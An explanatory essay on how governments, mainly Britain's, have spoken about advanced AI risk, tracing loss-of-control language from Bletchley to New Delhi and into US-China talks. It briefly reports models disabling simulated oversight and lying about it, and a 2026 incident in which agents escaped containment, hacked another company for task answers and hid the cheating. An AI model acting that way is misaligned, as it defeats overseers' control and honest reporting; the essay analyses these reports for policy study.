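# Government and Public Attitudes to the Risks of Advanced AI, and How Official Statements Shape Policy

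## What counts as an official attitude to AI risk?

Governments now often speak about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and people use it to make sexual images of others without consent. In the future, people might be unable to control more advanced systems. Ministers address both present and future dangers in speeches, parliaments, policy papers and international declarations, including the one governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023. Pollsters also ask the public how worried it is. Political scientists have long studied how far official statements and public opinion shape policy, but the question remains open for AI.

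We can't observe a government's attitude to AI risk directly, but we can read its official statements, meaning those for which it is answerable. Britain has an unusually full record of such statements since 2023. Several of their central terms need explaining, because officials use them loosely and experts disagree about what they mean.

### The basic terms

*Advanced AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the more capable ones that people expect to follow. Officials often call these "frontier AI". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas a specialised system performs one. The systems that count as advanced change over time, so a minister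 who spoke of frontier AI in 2023 meant different systems from one who uses the phrase in 2026, and words that were cautious about the earlier systems may be complacent about the later ones.

*Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in *all* cognitive tasks. The difference would matter in a law, because a system that beat people at everything except one skill would not meet the stricter definition.

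*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, counting only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a different range of outcomes. Loss of control can be passive or active. In the passive form, people stop exercising real oversight, perhaps because the system's decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because competitors who automate more are gaining an advantage. In the active form, the system itself undermines control, either because someone built it to do so or because it is "misaligned", meaning its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intended. According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully,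 and a deployment that gives the system the access to do harm.

Some experts think the active route could end in human extinction. Others think that the capabilities will never arrive, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems could not yet cause such a loss. They also reported that the length of task AI agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a judgment of that kind goes out of date quickly.

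*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes extinction alone as the primary meaning, because prominent writers switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without distinguishing them. Existential risk should also be kept separate from loss of control, with which it is easily confused. An AI system that escaped its operators inside one bank's network would be out of control but would not threaten anyone's survival. Human survival might also be threatened without any loss of control, if someone used a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen.

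*Present harms* are the damage that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, privacy loss and job loss. These harms are not always well measured. Bengio and colleagues found ample evidence of AI-enabled scams and intimate imagery but little systematic data on how common they are. They found no effect on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

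### The trouble with "near-term" and "speculative"

Officials and researchers often divide AI risks into near-term problems and long-term or speculative ones, but these categories fit the risks poorly. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed published definitions and found four separate criteria: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A single author could switch between criteria. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date (what society is "grappling with today") and long-term ones by how advanced the technology would have to be.

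This matters because people who use the labels end up answering claims their opponents did not make. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that the two men disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem today.

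Actual risks do not fit neatly into categories such as near-term and long-term. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That danger is near-term, uncertain, and potentially enormous. Biased decision systems are already in use and well understood, but their effects on inequality could last for generations. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) adds that today's problems partly determine how vulnerable a society will be to later ones, so even someone who cared only about the distant future would have reason to work on today's problems.

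"Speculative" has a similar defect. It can mean that there is no evidence, that the evidence comes only from laboratories and theory, or that nobody can put a number on the likelihood. For loss of control, the second and third readings are defensible, but the first is wrong, because researchers have seen models disable simulated oversight mechanisms in experiments and then make false statements about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, objects to the label on similar grounds. So when a minister calls a danger speculative or long-term, it is worth checking whether the minister has also said how soon, how certain and how bad they think it is.

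### From an interview remark to a bill

Official statements differ in weight as well as wording. Their weight can reasonably be judged by how many people had to agree to them beforehand and how much it would hurt the government to go back on them. In Britain, the rules for clearing statements are mostly in the *Ministerial Code* (2025), the prime minister's rulebook for ministers. The table lists types of statement from weakest to strongest. Where the Code has a relevant rule, the table follows the October 2025 edition, which the Cabinet Office updated on 29 June 2026.

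| Kind of statement | Who clears it | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Interview remark | The No. 10 press office agrees to major interviews in advance; nobody clears the exact words | The minister must stay within collective policy; no duty to act follows |
| Speech | No. 10 sees the policy content of major speeches in draft, at least 24 hours ahead | The government's reputation; a later speech can reverse it |
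| Answer to a legislator | Officials draft and a minister approves a written answer; a minister improvises many spoken ones | A duty of accuracy: the Code expects a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament to offer to resign |
| Written statement | The department, with No. 10 and the government's business managers in Parliament having early notice | The same duty, and a formal record of what the policy is |
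| Policy paper | Usually a cabinet committee; papers with major policy go round the whole cabinet | Every minister has to defend it; it is not law |
| Signed declaration | The prime minister or a senior minister, with colleagues' agreement on major policy | A political promise to other governments, which no court enforces |
| Bill | A cabinet committee before it reaches Parliament | Nobody until Parliament passes it, then everyone whom it covers |

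The form of an official statement can be a poor guide to its content. The Bletchley Declaration ranks high in the table, but on loss of control its signatories mainly affirmed an urgent need to understand the risk better. An observer would learn more from a speech that named a sum of money and a date. Policy papers also differ in purpose, since a white paper sets out policy while a green paper is only for consultation.

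News also arrives in a different order from the one in the table. Under the Code, ministers should announce the most important policies to Parliament first. Local Government Lawyer's *Select committee calls for 'Parliament first' reset on policy announcements* reports a complaint by a committee of MPs that ministers often brief the press instead. In June 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), the government declined to change "should" to "must", arguing that Parliament is not always sitting. The prime minister remains the final judge of any breach and so decides how strictly the rule is applied.

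### Attention, position, commitment

An official statement can show *attention*, meaning that the government is discussing an issue, a *position*, which is what it believes about the issue, or a *commitment*, which is what it promises to do. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, named AI systems that might evade human control among the potential future risks his service had to think about. In the speech, quoted by the House of Lords Library, he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. His remarks mainly show attention, with the beginnings of a position. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took a mild position when he wrote that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". The King's Speech of July 2024,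 which set out the government's legislative plans, made a commitment by reaffirming Labour's election promise of binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. By January 2026 the government had not published a bill to introduce them.

Most official paragraphs mix the three. Here is an invented one, in the usual style. (The AI Security Institute, or AISI, is the government body that tests advanced AI; until February 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.)

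> The government is following the debate about superintelligence closely. Some experts believe it could arrive by 2035. We regard loss of control as a serious risk to national security. The AI Security Institute is already testing the most capable models for this risk. By the end of July we will publish a consultation on giving the Institute legal powers, and we will keep the case for further legislation under review.

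Clause by clause:

- "Following the debate … closely" is attention.
- "Some experts believe" is attention too. The minister is reporting other people's belief and could privately think them wrong.
- "We regard loss of control as a serious risk" is a position, and the only one in the paragraph.
- "Already testing" describes the result of an earlier commitment. It is useful evidence that money has followed words at some point, but it promises nothing new.
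- "By the end of July we will publish a consultation" is a commitment with a date on it. Its object is a document that asks questions. The legal powers themselves remain unpromised.
- "Keep the case … under review" has the grammar of a commitment and the content of attention.

The last two clauses suggest that real statements can be tested by asking what would have to happen for a clause to count as broken. The minister has broken a promise if July ends with no consultation, but no event could show that the minister had failed to keep something under review.

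### Why one minister is not the government

On 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked in the House of Lords when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, a government whip, replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the transcript on Westminster Brief, the questioner then thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was expected within the next couple of years, although he had not said this and had only reported what some experts thought.

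Eight days earlier, a technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, had told the same chamber that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a written answer of 17 December 2025, she had said that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A reader who saw only one of these three statements could report that the government expected superintelligence by 2030, or doubted it, or was alarmed by it. The statements are consistent, and together they show that the government offered no forecast of its own but thought the possibility worth preparing for.

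British ministers who all use the same words may be obeying a rule rather than sharing a belief. Under collective responsibility, as the Institute for Government describes it, ministers argue freely in private, but once the cabinet has agreed a position they must support it in public or resign. The Ministerial Code also forbids them to disclose one another's individual views. Collective responsibility is a convention that no statute regulates, as the House of Commons Library (2004) noted, and prime ministers can overlook breaches. Ministers also think aloud before the cabinet has made a decision. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee that she was inclined to act in "specific areas" rather than through one large AI bill. Her statement was good evidence of her own thinking but weaker evidence of the cabinet's.

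Some documents look like official statements but are not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a foreword by Narayan, and staff of the AI Security Institute served in its secretariat, but its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. It would therefore be a mistake to quote its passages on extinction as British policy.

### How an issue reaches the policy agenda

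Even a sincere and collectively agreed position may lead to no action. The *policy agenda* is the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time, and far more problems compete for a place on it than it can hold. The standard account of how a problem gets onto the agenda is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework as a way to explain policymaking when there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem, as is largely the case with AI.

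Kingdon rejected the tidy sequence in which a politician spots a problem, officials work out options and the politician picks the best. He thought that three "streams" run separately, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, set them out:

1. In the *problem* stream, attention lurches from issue to issue, often after a dramatic event, and bears no fixed relation to how serious each issue is.
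2. In the *policy* stream, specialists develop solutions slowly, usually before anyone in power wants them. They trim each proposal until it seems workable, affordable and acceptable.
3. In the *politics* stream, those in power gain or lose the motive and the opportunity to act, for example through a change of government or of public mood.

Major change needs all three at once, during a short "policy window", and most windows close before anyone uses them. Such change usually also needs a policy entrepreneur, someone with the persistence and connections to attach a ready solution to a current problem.

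McCallum's speech belongs to the problem stream. The policy stream already included proposals from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, for compulsory testing of general-purpose models before release, and from the campaign group ControlAI for a ban on developing superintelligence. Whether either proposal went further depended on the politics stream, and a security chief's speech provides very little information about that.

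Kingdon based his account on the United States. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40* (2024), argue that parties matter much more in parliamentary systems, both in deciding what is politically possible and in developing solutions, so for Britain the governing party's intentions deserve more weight than Kingdon's cases would suggest. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) finds the framework useful for explaining why agenda-setting looks random but has underlying patterns. It also lists weaknesses, including that the framework doesn't explain well why many policies stay the same for so long. The framework can also be misused in hindsight. If the only evidence that a policy window was open is that a law passed, the window doesn't explain why the law passed, so the three streams have to be identified before the outcome is known.

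Kingdon observed that a problem may receive sustained attention only once policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, a rise in ministerial statements about loss of control could result from a policy already in preparation, and counting the statements would not show whether they or the policy came first.

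## How did loss of control over AI enter official language?

Some British specialists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since about 2012, but officials who discussed regulation in those years were mostly concerned with bias and discrimination. In March 2023 the government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. It also mentioned existential risk, though not prominently. It proposed a new central function to look at risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies such risks, picked out this passage in its response.

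The idea of losing control over AI had already appeared in a policy paper, as an example in a job description. By the end of October the prime minister had discussed it in a major speech, and within another week China and the United States had endorsed a milder version.

### Two warnings in the spring of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. This open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter asked whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate away every job, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether to "risk loss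 of control of our civilization".

This list included both present harms and extreme risks. So did the footnotes, which cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* a few lines from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the harms of existing language models. Losing control *of our civilization* is also a broader and vaguer idea than losing control of an AI system, and officials later settled on something closer to the narrower idea.

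The second warning, issued on 30 May, was a single sentence. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation, but the sentence itself included neither those risks nor loss of control.

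Unlike the pause letter, the extinction statement contained no demand, deadline or threat of state action, so a government could agree with every word without doing anything in particular. That probably helped it spread. The next day, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) contrasted the warning with a British government that was "keenly light touch".

### Two leaders quote the same sentence

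Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, fifteen weeks after its publication. In the speech, published as the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she used the statement to support three "pillars": guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the AI Act, a law that the Commission had proposed in 2021 and that was nearly finished. Governance included a global scientific panel on AI, like the one that advises governments on climate change. To guide innovation, she offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers.

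None of this amounted to a new policy on extinction. The Commission had drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT existed and before anyone wrote the sentence she quoted. This is very close to what Kingdon would predict, because the solution was ready and a frightening description of the problem gave legislators a reason to hurry.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, used the same quotation six weeks later, on 26 October. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, went further than von der Leyen by describing the mechanism. He started with weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity "could lose control of AI completely", through what people sometimes call superintelligence. He combined the two warnings of the spring, moving from the letter's fear about control to the statement's sentence about extinction.

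He immediately softened this, saying that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued, roughly, that a leader should act because the consequences would be incredibly serious, even though the probability was low and uncertain. He chose to found the AI Safety Institute, hold a summit and propose an expert panel. He in effect rejected quick regulation as "a point of principle", because he wanted a presumption in favour of innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

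Much of the speech was about money. Sunak cited the £100 million he had put into a safety taskforce, alongside almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers. He also argued that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment, so even at the height of official alarm he was promoting safety partly as an economic strategy. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that some experts thought he still gave too much attention to speculative catastrophe.

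### What governments signed at Bletchley

Sunak wanted the summit to produce the first international statement on the nature of these risks, and it did. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

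The declaration's signatories wrote of substantial risks from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", diplomatic wording for the possibility that a system does something other than what people wanted. The terms "loss of control", "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence" do not appear. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields that worried them most, and disinformation as a risk that advanced systems might amplify.

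The declaration discusses bias and privacy earlier, in a paragraph on AI already used in housing, employment, health care and justice. The governments said that fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection, among other issues, need to be addressed. They called these issues critically important and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. For advanced AI, they called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of what to do about them. Although this wording, read literally, suggests that the governments were readier to act on present harms than on catastrophic ones, the paragraph on present harms mostly welcomes work under way elsewhere, and the programme at the end of the declaration deals with advanced AI.

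Under that programme, the governments would identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, and each would develop policies based on risk, while recognising that "our approaches may differ". They also resolved to support a network of research on safety. The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times between them, most notably in a promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The nearest thing to a breach of the declaration would have been a failure to meet again in 2024, and even there the signatories said only that they looked forward to meeting.

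British policy influenced the wording. The signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and Britain had used the term "pro-innovation" for its own approach in its March white paper. As host, Britain had combined the new alarm about AI with its existing preference for light regulation in one document.

The more concrete results were outside the declaration. In a written statement to Parliament, the UK government listed the new safety institute and a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

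### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced the series' most explicit passage about control, in a statement signed by ministers but not leaders. The Australian government published the summit's three texts together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the leaders' declaration, ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not mention catastrophe or control. The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission.

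This improves on "issues of control" because an evaluator can test whether a model deceives its overseers or tries to copy itself. The ministers' word "propensity" also separates what a model tends to do from what it can do. The language had softened from "catastrophic" to "severe". The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Of all the texts in the series, this one came closest to a dated commitment on extreme risk. China, Brazil and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley text but were not parties to this one.

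The declaration from the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 contained no thresholds and no passage on catastrophic harm or control. It begins with the public interest, digital divides and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and it records the summit series' first discussion of AI's energy use (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, including China, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

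JD Vance, the American vice president, had been in office for three weeks when he told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He was there to talk about AI opportunity, according to remarks quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". According to DW, he also warned that countries which took cheap technology from authoritarian states were "chaining" themselves to a master who would infiltrate their information infrastructure. This was a warning about foreign governments controlling AI, and he did not raise the possibility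 that AI might escape everyone's control.

The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no official reasons for refusing to sign. CSIS reported that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity.

A British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security". By this account, the text was too weak. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the declaration did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", and denied following the Americans. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international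 AI declaration*, that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with.

Five months later, Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, gave a written answer to Lord Effingham, who had put the question to her in the Lords. Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation almost word for word, adding that Britain had signed separate agreements at Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and that the government still had an ambition to legislate on AI. She did not say which harder questions the declaration had avoided. The public explanation does not mention loss of control, although "national security" could cover it, and AISI had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in the month of the summit.

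The change in vocabulary was complete by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". One sentence seems to be based on the statement from Bletchley, where governments had affirmed that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". In New Delhi, they noted that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects".

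| Text | Extreme risk | Present harms | Opportunity | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm, "issues of control" | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Health, education, clean energy | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "Severe" risks; models that evade oversight, deceive or copy themselves | Privacy, accountability, energy use | Innovation as a goal beside safety; better public services | 27 countries and the EU |
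| Paris, February 2025 | Neither catastrophic harm nor control | Digital divides, energy use | AI for the public interest and for development | 61 countries and blocs, without the US and UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; "security aspects" only | Energy demand, need for new skills | Growth, wide adoption, affordable access | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The New Delhi text omits extreme risk, and it does not focus on present harms instead. Bias and privacy, both prominent at Bletchley, are also missing.

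Britain and the United States both signed in New Delhi, which makes Britain's explanation for not signing in Paris harder to accept. Britain had objected that the Paris declaration was vague about governance and silent on national security, but the New Delhi declaration was even vaguer about governance and no better on national security. The government may have thought a document with so little in it was harmless to sign, or it may not have wanted to offend India, where it was looking for trade. It may also have followed Washington both times, whatever Downing Street said. The American choice is easier to explain. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that his country totally rejected "global governance of AI", but Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington could still accept a text limited to voluntary, non-binding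 cooperation.

### Why the language rose and then retreated

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a subject for prime ministers, but it doesn't explain their choice of words well. Four months later, the British white paper still mentioned existential risk only in passing, although white papers take a long time to draft and this one may have been behind events. ChatGPT explains the retreat even less well. AI systems improved enormously between Bletchley and New Delhi, so if official language had followed the technology, the 2026 declaration would have expressed the most concern of the four.

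Expert lobbying is a better-supported explanation for the rise. Von der Leyen and Sunak both quoted the extinction statement in full, and Sunak cited AI developers' own warnings as his reason for acting. The experts' vocabulary also reached officials through a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) told the technology department that concern about "societal-scale risks", a phrase from the statement, had grown since the white paper. These examples show where the words came from, but they are weaker evidence that the experts changed what governments did, since von der Leyen attached their sentence to a law she already had.

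Experts continued to speak out afterwards. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. More than 134,000 people signed it, over four times as many as signed the pause letter. A few months later, governments agreed to a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". Signatures are a crude measure of pressure, but outside pressure clearly wasn't enough to keep the subject in the summit texts.

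Changes of government explain the new language in the United States, but mostly not elsewhere. Joe Biden's administration had signed at Bletchley and issued an executive order on AI safety, and Vance's speech deliberately broke with its approach. But Emmanuel Macron was president of France throughout, and Narendra Modi's government signed the Bletchley text before it hosted the New Delhi summit. In Britain, Labour came to power in July 2024 promising more binding rules for the most powerful models than Sunak had wanted. In May 2024, six months before Donald Trump won his election, the Seoul leaders were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the title by then.

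The remaining factor is competition for investment. France announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments around its summit. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost from India's summit at $200 billion. Before the New Delhi summit, the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) advertised more than £100 billion of private investment since the 2024 election and called AI "the engine of renewal". In it, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, gave half a sentence to "robust and fair safety standards". It did not mention loss of control, which Sunak had raised before his own summit.

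The desire for investment explains the retreat better than the other explanations do, because it applies to countries whose governments did not change. But it can't be the full explanation, since Sunak wanted investment just as much in 2023 and thought that talking about safety would help him get it. Governments seem to have stopped believing that promoting safety was a good way to attract investors. This remains an inference from what they chose to advertise, since I know of no document in which a government admits to that reasoning.

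The guest list changed too. Bletchley was a closed meeting about risk, while the summit in India admitted 300,000 people and invited governments whose main fear, according to Brookings, was being shut out of AI altogether. A text that ninety countries can accept will usually contain weaker commitments than one negotiated among twenty-eight. Each of the four summits also had a different host, who set its theme, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the host from a worldwide change in attitudes.

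Not all governments had changed their views. Narayan, who went to New Delhi with a message about jobs and waiting times, had written two months earlier that loss of control warranted close attention. Bengio presented the new edition of his safety report at the summit, and the international network of safety institutes was still meeting.

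## What do governments outside Britain say now?

Summit declarations are compromises among dozens of governments, so they are poor evidence of what any one of them thinks. National statements are better evidence, and can be compared by whether the government names loss of control, how likely it says this is, which harms it puts first, and what action it has attached to the statement. In the statements of 2025 and 2026 below, several governments named loss of control more plainly than they had at Bletchley, while the American president ridiculed people who feared catastrophe. None of the governments gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

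### The American plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Three officials, including Kratsios and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed the introduction, which described the AI race as "America's to win". The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan, according to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. The administration had already taken "safety" out of the name of the American AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

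The plan kept much of the substance under other names. It has passages on evaluation, control and interpretability, which means working out why a model produces what it does. The White House acknowledged that people understand the inner workings of frontier systems poorly, which makes it hard to predict what a given system will do. It worried that armed forces can't easily rely on a tool they can't predict, and it recommended a research programme on interpretability and control under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The White House was addressing a technical problem that could lead to loss of control, but it did not describe a system that resists its operators.

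The Institute for Law & AI, an American research body, expected all three of the plan's interpretability proposals to be useful for frontier AI security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan. That description is generous, because the subject takes up one of about fifteen headings in the first of three parts, and most of the other headings concern deregulation, faster adoption or scientific research.

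The White House was most concrete about the dangers of biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and foreign adversaries. It also covered some present harms, namely deepfakes and the need to retrain workers, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies. It wanted the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The administration had therefore dropped some present harms from its list, as well as the word "safety".

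The plan's goals are nonbinding, as *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (McDermott Will & Schulte, 2025) points out, and they apply mainly to the government itself. Under the plan, CAISI would test advanced models in partnership with developers, but the plan gave it no power to demand a model from a company that refused. A few states, including California and New York, have since passed laws that go further.

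### Trump's "super intelligence"

By September 2026 the debate about AI risk included a real incident, which had become public in July. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assigned task, and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People regained control, so this would not count as loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition. But the agents still evaded the people responsible for them, and did so outside the laboratory.

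A United Nations scientific panel wrote a brief on the incident. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the panel saw a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the General Assembly on 22 September by calling for more oversight.

Donald Trump spoke less than an hour later and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He compared fears of AI to warnings about global warming, and said the same people now claimed "AI is going to kill us all". He gave no probability, but the comparison makes little sense unless he thinks the danger is negligible. The harm he took seriously was losing to China. He said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

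Trump also announced that the technology would now officially be called "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it "sound fake". World leaders who spoke after him kept the old name. The new name makes American statements easy to misread. When a White House document now mentions superintelligence, or "SI", it may mean any AI, including ordinary tools such as spam filters. A count of how often American officials use the word would show a sharp rise after September 2026, but that would not be evidence that they had become more worried about systems that exceed human ability.

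Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a nonissue. He thought the useful debate was about which mechanisms provide control. Later that week, Trump said he intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and cited the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Prosecutors usually act after someone has broken a law. That can work for fraud, where there is a culprit and courts can order compensation, but it works poorly for accidents that might be impossible to reverse.

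Trump's resistance also separated him from much of the industry he was defending. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for more government oversight.

### What Trump and Xi left unwritten

Trump was more willing to discuss AI risk with China than to regulate it at home. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two governments planned their first official dialogue on AI in Trump's current term, after he and Xi Jinping, China's president, talked about AI at a summit in May 2026. Officials expected to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition.

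When Xi visited Washington in late September, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet promised a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a channel through which each government could contact the other about serious incidents. The deadline makes it possible to check whether the meeting takes place as promised. The channel is harder to assess because the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what either government would have to disclose. For example, the fact sheet does not settle whether Beijing would have to report an incident in which a thousand Chinese agents hacked an American company.

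CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use Trump's new term for AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, despite its name.

The two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without discussing how to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

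The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made the most specific claim. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and vaguer. A week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

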